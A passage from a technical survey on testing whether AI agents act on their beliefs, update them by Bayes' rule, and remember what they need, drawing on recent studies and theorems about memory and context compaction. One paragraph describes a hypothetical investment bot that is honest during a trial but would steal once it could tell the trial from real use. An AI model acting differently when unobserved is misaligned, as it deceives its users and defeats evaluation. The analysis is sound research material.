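| 1 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
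| 0 | 0.015 | 0 |

The shares rise with the stated probability. Among runs with the same stated probability, the choice of door gives no further information about where the prize is. The agent passes both tests by a wide margin, although it would find the prize more often by following the majority. These data can't distinguish its neglect of two signs from random error. A tester who also knew which signs it saw on each run would notice that its choices aren't random.

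Researchers can test whether a model uses its confidence by intervening on that confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, identified a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal activations that distinguished high confidence from low. Pushing the activations towards high confidence made the model abstain less often, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more often. However, they chose the high-confidence examples by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain, so the direction may partly represent an inclination to abstain. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for the probabilities that the model gave to its possible answers.

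In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated gpt-oss-20b's beliefs from its activations in a small maze with a key and a locked door. They used its moves to infer the value it placed on each state, then calculated how much expected value each move lost compared with the best move under the estimated belief. This loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, even though the estimated belief became less precise. But after reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45% of moves in new states, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Much of the apparent loss may therefore come from errors in the inferred values.

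### Agents that search or forget

Yamin et al. and Smolin and Wilder both judge one decision at a time. In a longer task, their monotonicity condition can reject an optimal agent. Suppose an agent believes with probability $p$ that a prize worth 1 is behind the left door, and otherwise that it is behind the right door. The agent can either take a sure 0.7 or walk on and open one door. Walking on is worth the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so the agent should walk on if $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9 but take the 0.7 if $p$ is 0.5. The probability of walking on therefore falls and then rises as $p$ increases, and no utility function that the test allows can explain this pattern.

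The condition fails here because the value of walking on depends on what the agent does next. A tester can restore it by treating whole plans as actions, such as "walk on and open the left door", because the expected utility of a fixed plan is linear in the belief. But with two actions and two observations per step, a five-step task already has about two billion plans. The tester would also need to know what the agent would have done after observations that never occurred. With a language model, the tester can find this out by replaying the conversation with different observations.

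The sufficiency condition is easier to extend. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking an agent's beliefs because an optimal policy needs only the belief state from the history. The tester should therefore ask about everything in the hidden state that affects later payoffs, and compare only decisions with the same time left. Some studies already collect beliefs at every step. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), models gave a belief and a decision after each observation. Most made similar decisions when they had similar beliefs, but this doesn't show whether they gathered the right amount of information.

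A simpler approach is to ask the model whether continuing is worthwhile. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool that sometimes stopped returning anything relevant. At each step, in separate copies of the conversation, they asked whether the last result was useful and how likely the model was to succeed if it continued or if it answered immediately. The models identified useless results 97–100% of the time but usually kept searching. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 decision points, but it did so at only 32 of them. The basic prompt didn't mention that searches were limited or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When Zhang and colleagues added this, the smaller models mostly waited until their last permitted action to answer.

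The estimated chance of success from continuing also depends on how well the agent expects to use what it finds. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) instead calculates the benefit of a test as the reduction in later costs if the agent then acts optimally. Seven models chose unnecessary tests 108 times, and 61 of those tests had no benefit. Some of those 61 could have changed the model's beliefs, but not in a way that would have improved its later decisions.

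If the agent forgets, the tester has to ask what it believes while it is in the memory state in which it acts. Suppose a model reads the 80% sign, loses it from its context window and then guesses when it reaches the doors. It gives the indicated door a probability of 0.8 if asked at the entrance, but 0.5 if asked at the doors, which fits its guess. A tester who used only the first answer would conclude that the agent ignores its belief. The tester still needs both answers to detect that the agent has forgotten the sign.

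Absentmindedness makes a stated probability harder to interpret. Sleeping Beauty may say that the probability of Heads is 1/2 or 1/3. If the tester leaves her utilities open, both answers can fit the same choices. If the tester fixes the payoffs of her bets, 1/2 must be paired with evidential decision theory and 1/3 with causal decision theory, so the tester must know which belief rule she uses before judging whether her bets fit her belief.

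## Do an agent's beliefs change as they should?

An agent can act on its beliefs at every decision and still update them badly. If a tester asks the agent the same question about its beliefs at several points in a task, the answers can reveal whether it updates by Bayes' rule. The tester doesn't need to know what the agent observed, what it wants or which belief would have been correct.

### Changes that the agent can't predict

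Suppose an agent gives the left door a probability of 0.6 of hiding the prize, and expects that after the next sign it will give 0.7 on average. It then already has grounds for a higher probability and should raise it at once. If an agent has perfect recall and updates by Bayes' rule, the average of its possible next beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its present belief $\pi_t$:

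$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_0, \dots, \pi_t] = \pi_t.$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The agent may still know which way its belief will probably move. After one sign that is right 80% of the time, it assigns probability 0.8 to the indicated door. A second sign of the same kind will agree with probability 0.68, raising the belief to about 0.94, or disagree with probability 0.32, lowering it to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly.

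Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test from this property for beliefs about a yes-or-no question. They measure the movement of a belief by its squared change and its uncertainty by $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is largest at 1/2. For one step, the movement $m_t$ and the reduction in uncertainty $r_t$ are

$$m_t = (\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t)^2, \qquad r_t = \pi_t(1-\pi_t) - \pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1}).$$

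Expanding both expressions gives

$$m_t - r_t = (2\pi_t - 1)(\pi_t - \pi_{t+1}).$$

At time $t$ the agent knows $\pi_t$, and the expected value of $\pi_t - \pi_{t+1}$ is zero, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Over any number of steps, expected movement therefore equals expected uncertainty reduction. Excess movement means beliefs tend to fall back towards 1/2.

In the example with two signs, the first sign moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. Movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. The second sign adds an expected movement of 0.68 × 0.141² + 0.32 × 0.3², or about 0.042, and expected uncertainty again falls by the same amount, to 0.118. The two totals can differ on a single run. If the signs disagree, the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 and back, which is a movement of 0.18 with no reduction in uncertainty. If they agree, uncertainty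 falls by more than the movement, so the totals are equal on average.

The tester therefore averages the excess over many steps and checks whether the average differs significantly from zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this test only if total movement in the data is at least 3. If the beliefs swing wildly, a single run can be enough to show that an agent is unlikely to be Bayesian. A Bayesian agent that starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has an expected total movement of 0.25. Movement is never negative, so the chance that it reaches 5 is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin lower this threshold to about 2.07 with a more elaborate proof. They also applied the test to over three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, whose beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell.

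### The forgotten sign

Suppose an agent reads one sign at the entrance and forgets the reading before it reaches the doors. On every run, its belief goes from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, then returns to 0.5. Total movement is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and the reduction in uncertainty is zero, so the agent fails the test even though each of its beliefs was right given what it remembered at the time.

The property fails at the second step because the change is now predictable. A belief of 0.8 always falls. Even an agent that knows it will forget the sign should still report 0.8 while it remembers it, because the indicated door is correct 80% of the time. Whenever an agent completely forgets a signal, its expected movement is twice the variance of the belief it held while it remembered the signal, and its uncertainty returns to its initial level.

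Augenblick and Rabin describe a similar case, a forecaster who bases each report on the latest signal alone. Events this forecaster calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, but the forecasts never settle, so the forecaster fails the movement test. They treat this as an extreme form of base-rate neglect, the tendency to give earlier information too little weight. For an agent that can remember only one signal, relying on the latest one may be the best available policy.

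The test can also distinguish two agents that looked identical at the corridor's junction. The agent that went past the sign in the dark holds a belief of 0.5 throughout, so it passes the test. The agent that read the sign and then forgot it fails, provided the tester asks for its belief while it still remembers the sign.

### Faulty inference or faulty memory?

Agents that overreact to new evidence also produce excess movement, so a tester can't identify the cause from excess movement alone. A tester who knows the signals can compare the agent's movement and uncertainty reduction separately with those of a Bayesian who remembers everything. The table gives expected totals for three agents that see two signs, each right 80% of the time.

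| Agent | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers both signs and applies Bayes' rule | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Remembers only the latest sign | 0.205 | 0.090 |
| Remembers both signs but counts each one twice | 0.259 | 0.167 |

Both faulty agents change their beliefs too much, but the forgetful one ends up less certain than the Bayesian, while the overreacting one ends up more certain. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this pattern holds in general for repeated signals of equal strength, although it may take time to appear for base-rate neglect.

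A more direct method is to give the agent its record back. At the doors, the tester tells the agent what the sign said and asks again. If the belief returns to 0.8, the agent can interpret the sign and had only forgotten what it said. If the belief stays at 0.5 or jumps to 0.99, the agent's inference is at fault. The tester must say that this is the earlier reading, because an agent that still remembered it might otherwise count it as a second sign and answer 0.94. The tester can also repeat the task with the full record in view at every step. Any excess movement that then disappears was probably due to memory.

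In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how well models draw inferences when they can see the full record. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. Each prompt contained the prior, the probabilities governing the experiments, and every result so far, and the model had to state the probability of each class. Without reasoning, all five models did poorly. After several experiments, they assigned the true class, on average, a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian that also chose its own experiments.

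The three models that supported reasoning gave nearly exact probabilities when it was switched on, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian throughout. In a harder version, where no simple formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose to use a simulation but made up its output. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. So recent models can update their beliefs well if they have the whole record, stated probabilities and enough computation. But researchers have tested belief changes mostly on tasks that don't state the probabilities.

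### Reasoning without new evidence

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes of belief while a model reasons. For each kind of task they fitted the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is the belief before a step of reasoning, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the part the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score is the slope $\beta_1$, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means that the model tends to grow more confident in whatever it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

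Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned step by step about future events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.1 means that if one belief starts 10 percentage points higher than another, its next change is on average 1 point higher. When two copies of a model debated future events instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

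A positive score doesn't always indicate a mistake, because a model that starts out too cautious and reasons its way to well-founded confidence also gets one. For forecasts, however, predictions were less accurate when scores were further from zero, which suggests real errors. He et al. could not show the same link for papers.

Another weakness of their measurements is that the beliefs were supplied by a second model, which read the reasoning and was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The score may therefore partly measure how persuasive the reasoning was to that model.

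In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly from the model's output. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. A model's own answers add no new information about the question, so its probabilities should stay the same on average. Llama's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Drift was smaller if the prompt already contained a few answers that the model had given independently, or if Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

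The settled beliefs could still be inaccurate. On a test of common sense, Llama's settled answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered the question once in the ordinary way. With five earlier answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 13 to 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure that a model's probabilities are well calibrated.

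### When evidence keeps arriving

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, plan sequences of experiments. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a small batch of candidates, such as proteins or reaction conditions, and received results from existing laboratory data. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model considered each option, such as each possible temperature, to be part of the best candidate.

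Such estimates are noisy, and noise alone can make a rational agent look irrational. Suppose each measured belief equals the true belief plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. Every measured change contains two errors, so expected movement rises by $2\sigma^2$ per step, while the expected reduction in uncertainty stays the same if the noise is constant. The Martingale Score suffers as well. An error that makes one belief look too high also makes the next change look too low, so the slope for a rational agent becomes

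$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{\text{Var}(b) + \sigma^2},$$

where $\text{Var}(b)$ is the variance of the true beliefs. If He and colleagues' measurements contained independent noise of this kind, their positive scores would understate the entrenchment.

Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from reversals in the measured beliefs. An error that raises one measured change lowers the next by the same amount, so for a rational agent, −2 times the product of consecutive changes averages $2\sigma^2$. They subtract this estimate from the excess movement. To correct the slope, they use the belief from one step earlier, which removes the shared error. On a simulated Bayesian agent with added noise, the corrections changed the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001 and the slope from −0.035 to 0.002. Neither corrected value differed significantly from zero.

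After the corrections, the models still overreacted to new results on all six datasets where Akke and colleagues measured beliefs. Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. The models also overreacted when the prompt replaced the chemistry with unrelated words such as car and tree names, so mistaken chemical knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices instead of their reasoning gave the same result.

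The noise correction can hide forgetting. In the example of the forgotten sign, the belief rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.3, so the estimated noise is −2 × 0.3 × (−0.3) = 0.18. This equals the excess movement, so the correction would remove all of it. A tester can distinguish noise from forgetting by asking the agent for its belief several times at the same point, in separate copies of the conversation. The answers will scatter if the measurement is noisy, but they will all be close to 0.5 if the agent has forgotten the sign.

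Akke and colleagues also removed the past results from the prompt, leaving each model with a statistical tool fitted to those results. The models' choices became more exploratory, with no clear effect on overall performance. Having a record in the prompt can therefore change how a language model behaves as well as what it knows, which complicates any test that restores a lost record.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that LLMs updated their beliefs too little in long interactions. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b played a repeated two-action game, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player hides their role. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card. They also estimated the models' internal beliefs with linear probes, simple statistical models trained to predict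 the hidden fact from the network's activations. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons.

To judge updating, Sobotka and colleagues calculated how far each move should shift the odds. If one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays it 20% of the time, each A should multiply the odds of facing the first type by four, whether it comes in round 1 or round 15. They then measured the correlation between the correct shifts and the actual ones, both on a logarithmic scale. Early on, the correlation was much higher for internal beliefs than for verbal ones, but the correlation for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by turn 3 of the other two games. In the repeated game, the shifts in Llama's internal beliefs were about the right size at first and too small later.

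The prompt contained the whole history, but Llama may have used parts of it poorly, since the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to read from its activations and the middle ones the hardest. Some of the decline may also come from the probes, which were trained to predict the hidden fact, not to measure updating. But verbal beliefs, which don't depend on probes, also became less correlated with the correct shifts.

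The studies thus report that models become entrenched in their beliefs when they only reason, overreact to experimental results, and update too slowly late in a game. They used different models and tasks, so no single bias needs to explain all three errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people also make opposite errors, reacting too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If a tester pools tasks that produce opposite errors, the errors can cancel out and the agent can pass.

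### Wrong priors and beliefs that never move

The martingale property holds on average if outcomes are as likely as the agent thinks, but a tester observes outcomes as often as they really occur. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that the prize is on the left, but it is there only half the time. When the doors are opened, the belief moves to 1 or 0 equally often, so expected movement is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, while uncertainty falls by only 0.16. The excess is 0.18, the same as for the agent that forgot the sign, although this agent has forgotten nothing and updates correctly from its prior. If it believed 0.6 and the prize were on the left 80% of the time, expected movement would be 0.04 less than the fall in uncertainty, as if the agent had underreacted.

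A wrong view of the evidence has a similar effect. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) considers an agent that allows for the possibility that its signals come from a process other than the true one. Its average belief after a signal generally differs from its prior, even though it applies Bayes' rule to its own assumptions. A tester can test the updating alone by stating the prior and the reliability of the signals, as Filbry and colleagues did.

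Absentmindedness raises a different problem, because the thirder's rule makes beliefs change predictably. Suppose Sleeping Beauty's coin lands Heads with probability 0.8. A halfer assigns Heads 0.8 both on Sunday and whenever she wakes, so she passes the test. A thirder assigns it 0.8 on Sunday and 2/3 whenever she wakes. Her excess movement is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.667) = 0.08, so she fails, even though her beliefs lead to good choices when she combines them with causal decision theory.

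Passing is weak evidence of good updating. Any update that starts from exactly 1/2 passes, however wrong, because the factor $2\pi_t - 1$ is zero. For example, an agent that starts there and counts every sign twice would pass if it saw only one sign. An agent that never changes its belief also passes, since it has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. Revealing the truth at the end of each run exposes such an agent only if its fixed belief differs from the event's actual frequency. An agent that ignores a reliable sign and always says 0.5 about two equally likely doors still passes.

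## Does good performance show that an agent remembers enough?

An agent that gives both doors a probability of 0.5 may have forgotten the sign or ignored it from the start. A tester can learn more from its success rate. If the agent opens the correct door far more than half the time, and nothing at the doors shows which one is correct, it must have kept some trace of the sign. Recent theorems extend this reasoning from a single sign to everything an agent must know about its environment.

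### Two cues and two doors

Suppose an agent sees one of two equally likely cues, which shows whether the prize is behind the left or the right door. Let $a_L$ be the probability that it opens the left door after the left cue, and $a_R$ the probability that it opens the left door after the right cue. It finds the prize with probability

$$\tfrac12 a_L + \tfrac12 (1 - a_R) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (a_L - a_R).$$

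Each cue leads to a probability distribution over the agent's memory states at the doors. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Because the agent chooses a door from its memory state alone, $a_L - a_R$ can't exceed the distance $d$ between its two memory distributions, so its success rate is at most $1/2 + d/2$.

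If the agent's memory merges the two cues, $d$ is 0 and the agent succeeds half the time whatever it does. A success rate of 90% implies that $d$ is at least 0.8 and, by Fano's inequality, that the memory state carries at least 0.53 bits of information about the cue. The bounds are slightly weaker when the success rate is estimated from a finite number of runs. If an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 independent runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is above 86% and that $d$ is therefore at least 0.72.

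The argument works in only one direction, since an agent may remember the cue and still choose badly. It also requires the cues to be about equally likely. If the left cue appears 90% of the time, an agent that always opens the left door succeeds 90% of the time without remembering anything. The agent must also have nowhere outside its memory to store the cue. An agent that walks along the left wall after the left cue can tell which door to open from its position when it arrives.

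### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to agents that see the full state of their environment. These agents don't need memory to know the current state, so the result concerns what they must have learned about how the environment works. The paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

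Suppose a tester wants to estimate the probability that a gate opens when the agent pulls a lever. The tester asks the agent to step left or right, then pull the lever ten times. If the agent steps left, it succeeds if the gate opens at most $k$ times. If it steps right, it succeeds if the gate opens more than $k$ times. An optimal agent chooses the direction that is more likely to succeed. When the true probability is 0.3, it steps right for $k$ = 0, 1 and 2, and left from $k$ = 3 onwards. The switch comes at 3 only if the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the tester can estimate the probability from the agent's first steps, without watching the gate.

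Richens and colleagues prove that this method recovers every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 50 subgoals, its choices reveal a transition probability of 0.3 to within about 0.1. For rare transitions, the error can be larger than the probability itself. An agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state reveals nothing about these probabilities, because it can choose well without relying on their exact values.

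Because few agents perform well on every goal, Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals of every depth. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to build a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

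### Bets on future observations

Partial observation breaks this method, because the agent's choice then reflects a mixture of the hidden states it might be in. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets around the problem by asking the agent about future observations instead of hidden states. Nayebi calls the results "selection theorems", after a research programme that John Wentworth proposed in 2021. They rest on a simple bet:

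1. The tester stops the agent after a history $h$.
2. The tester names a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, such as "open the left door" and "see the prize". Given $h$, these actions lead to an observation in the set with probability $p$.
3. The agent bets yes or no.
4. The environment carries out the actions whatever the agent bet, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right.

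Let $m = |p - 1/2|$ be the margin of the bet and $w$ the probability that the agent picks the less likely side. Nayebi measures regret as the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses, which comes to

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}.$$

After a sign that is right 80% of the time, the margin is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. An agent that bets the wrong way one time in ten has a regret of 0.075, since it succeeds 74% of the time instead of 80%.

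An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly on most questions that aren't close to a coin toss. Suppose its regret averages 0.03 over all the histories and bets in the evaluation, and half of them have a margin of at least 0.3. On that half, it bets wrong at most 8% of the time. Unlike Richens and colleagues, Nayebi doesn't need a guarantee for every goal, and the agent may randomise.

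These bets show whether a probability $p$ is above or below 1/2, but not how large it is. An agent should bet the same way after reading a sign that is 60% reliable as after reading one that is 90% reliable, so even perfect bets can't distinguish the two cases. To estimate $p$, the tester offers the agent a choice between betting on the observation and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. With $K$ lotteries whose winning probabilities are evenly spaced, the share that the agent turns down estimates $p$ with an average squared error of at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret. With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15.

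The same bets show what the agent must remember. Take two histories that end with the same observation, and a bet where "yes" has a probability of at least $1/2+\gamma$ after one and at most $1/2-\gamma$ after the other. If the agent's memory merges the histories, it bets the same way after both, and whatever it gains on one it loses on the other. Its regret, averaged over the two, is at least

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

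An agent that merges the two readings of the 80% sign succeeds half the time instead of 80% of the time, so its regret, as a fraction of the best success rate, is 0.375. An agent whose regret averages 0.03 over pairs of histories can therefore merge the histories on at most 8% of the combinations of pair and bet that have this margin.

In Nayebi's theorem, two histories either share a memory state or they don't. The total variation calculation also covers unreliable memories. With the 80% sign, the agent's success rate is at most $0.5 + 0.3d$, so if the rate is 74%, $d$ is at least 0.8.

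### Goals the agent cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues and defines them by the hidden states. The agent receives only signals about these states, so it may reach a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes proves that if $\delta$ is below 1/2, the tester can still recover the transition probabilities, even when the agent randomises. At $\delta = 1/2$, the agent could choose its first step by coin toss every time, and the tester would learn nothing from its choices.

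This result holds even if all the hidden states look identical to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. After its first step, the agent can move at random and will eventually have pulled the lever ten times. It only has to know in advance which outcome is likelier. The theorem therefore proves that the agent knows how its environment works, but not that it remembers anything about the current run beyond having taken its first step.

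Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. Defining goals by what the agent observes would also change the result. If every state looked the same, the best policy for such goals wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a tester couldn't recover them from the policy. Which probabilities a tester could recover in less extreme cases is an open question.

| | Richens and colleagues | Nayebi | Cifuentes |
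|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees | The full state | Partial signals | Partial signals |
| Tasks | Either-or goals about states | Bets on future observations | Either-or goals about hidden states |
| Required performance | Near-optimal on every goal | Low regret on average | Near-optimal on every goal, with $\delta$ below 1/2 |
| The tester recovers | Transition probabilities | Predictions of observations, and histories the agent must keep apart | Transition probabilities |
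| Out of reach | Anything, if the agent handles only immediate goals | The size of a probability, without lotteries | What the agent remembers of the current run |

### A test for merged histories

Only Nayebi's theorem bears directly on memory, and a tester can apply its logic without any bets. The tester finds two histories that end with the same observation but call for different actions, then runs the agent many times from each. With a language model, this means replaying two versions of the conversation. If the agent chooses each action as often after one history as after the other, it treats the two alike.

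The tester can then calculate the loss. Let $\Delta(h,a)$ be how much less action $a$ is worth after history $h$ than the best action there. If the agent makes the choice only once per run, treating a set of histories alike costs at least

$$\min_a \sum_h P(h)\,\Delta(h,a)$$

compared with telling them apart. Suppose the prize is worth 4 behind the left door and 1 behind the right, and the two cues are equally likely. An agent that remembers the cue earns 2.5 on average. One that has merged the cues should always open the left door and earn 2, so merging costs it 0.5.

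The probabilities $P(h)$ must come from the agent's own policy. The forgetful agent that uses the side room reaches the doors only when the sign pointed right, so merging the two signs causes no loss there. A tester who assumed that both signs were equally likely at the doors would calculate a loss of 1/2.

Equal behaviour after two different histories also doesn't prove that the agent's memory states are equal. The agent may have stored the difference between the histories but failed to use it. This causes the same loss as forgetting the difference, but more memory won't fix it.

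### Different actions at the same belief

An agent can also make too many distinctions. If two histories lead to the same belief state with the same time left, an optimal agent doesn't need to tell them apart. A policy that depends only on the belief state and the time left is *belief-measurable*. Many trained agents have policies that aren't belief-measurable, and the tester has to decide whether that matters.

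With perfect recall and a reward that depends only on the hidden state and the action, an agent can take different actions at the same belief without loss only if those actions are tied for best. They are not tied for the agent that wants the prize and remembers three signs, each 80% reliable, but follows the first. The signs disagree in 48% of runs. In a third of those runs, the agent opens the less likely door, which lowers its chance of finding the prize from 0.8 to 0.2. Its overall chance of finding the prize is therefore 0.48 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.096 lower than if it followed the majority.

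The inconsistency itself does not lower the agent's reward. A second agent could look only at its belief and, when the signs disagree, open the less likely door at random a third of the time. It would be belief-measurable and earn exactly the same reward. A tester should therefore measure how often an agent chooses an inferior action, and treat inconsistency as a clue about where to look for such actions.

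The belief state is the wrong standard for a forgetful agent, such as one that can store only the first reading, because the agent may be unable to compute it.

Differences that affect only the agent's internal state are harmless too, unless they take up space it needs for something else. Nayebi's theorem rules out merging certain histories in memory, but it lets an agent make as many extra distinctions as it likes. To show that two successful agents must have the same memory states up to relabelling, Nayebi has to assume that neither makes distinctions the bets don't require. Most trained networks probably violate this assumption, since ordinary training doesn't force them to discard useless detail.

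### What remembering is worth

The value of recall is the ratio of the best expected payoff with perfect recall to the best without it, so it measures how much an agent loses by forgetting. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines it both for a single problem with given payoffs and for the worst case. Perfect recall here adds only information the agent once had.

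The absentminded driver earns 4/3 with his best policy. If he could remember whether he had already passed an exit, he would drive past the first, leave at the second and earn 4. The value of recall is the ratio of these two payoffs, which is 3. For a single agent without chance events, Berker and colleagues derive an upper limit on this ratio from the shape of the decision tree. To earn 4, the driver has to drive on once and leave once at exits that he can't tell apart, and no policy does this with a probability above 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Forgetting can therefore reduce his payoff by at most a factor of 4. The actual factor is smaller because he still earns 1 at the motel if he drives past both exits. If the motel were worth nothing, his best policy would earn 1 and the factor would be exactly 4.

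Chance is the other source of loss. If one of $n$ equally likely cues appears and the agent needs it later, forgetting it can cut the expected payoff from 1 to $1/n$. Without chance events or absentmindedness, forgetting does not reduce the payoff a single agent can achieve, as in the corridor with the lever.

The best payoff possible without memory also lets the tester certify that an agent remembers, because an agent that earns more must be remembering something. A driver who averages 2 over many nights can tell the exits apart at least some of the time. But in the corridor with the side room, the best forgetful policy earns 0.95 and the maximum is 1, so a tester needs very precise measurements to learn anything about memory from the agent's score.

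Remembering more can leave an agent worse off when other agents are involved. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a customer a free trial. If the bot can't tell the trial from a real investment, it behaves honestly in both, because stealing would probably expose it during the trial. With perfect recall, it would behave honestly during the trial and then steal the customer's money. The customer expects this and declines the offer, so both end up worse off than if the bot couldn't tell the difference.

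### Forgetting by design

Language model agents forget deliberately because their histories outgrow the context window. An agent could store the full record and write a new summary of it for every question, but this is slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) estimates that cutting a history from 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Most agents therefore replace the history with a summary and continue from there.

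*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) works out which histories an agent can safely merge. For a given question, a set of histories can share one memory state at a loss of at most $\epsilon$ exactly when a single action is within $\epsilon$ of the best action after each of them. The paper calls this the exact forgetting boundary. Two conversations about different subjects can therefore share a memory state if the same answer is best for both, but a one-word difference between conversations requires separate states if it changes the answer.

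Checking histories in pairs is not enough. Suppose an agent has three actions, and each is disastrous after a different one of three histories. Any two histories share a safe action, but no action is safe after all three. Deciding whether a given number of memory states can keep the loss below a given level is NP-complete.

The paper's own system, DeMem, starts with histories grouped together and separates them only when the data show that they need different answers. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about very long conversations, it scored 0.911 with GPT-4o-mini, against 0.888 for the best rival memory system. With GPT-4.1-mini, the scores were 0.920 and 0.906. Both gaps are smaller than the reported standard deviations of about 0.04, so the advantage over that rival is uncertain. The advantage over using no memory system is much clearer, since the two models scored only 0.681 and 0.763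 with the whole conversation in the prompt. Evidently, a model can have all the information it needs in its prompt and still fail to use it.

The forgetting boundary assumes that the agent already knows the question when it chooses what to recall, but an agent that compacts its context has to decide what to keep before the question arrives. Tirmazi and colleagues show that this second problem is equivalent to a classic one in which Alice knows the history, Bob knows the question, and Alice may send Bob a single message. For any given limit on error, the shortest summary is as long as the shortest message. The example with two cues and two doors is the simplest case, where the message is one bit long.

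Suppose a coding agent has noted the 1,000 software packages that a project depends on, out of $2^{40}$ possible names, and must later say whether the project uses any given package. To answer without error, the agent needs a summary of at least 30,000 bits. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for approximate lists, needs only about 9,600 bits if the agent may wrongly say yes for 1% of the packages not on the list. But if someone asks whether the project uses any of 100 packages with known security flaws, and it uses none, the 1% error rate per package gives a 63% chance of a false alarm.

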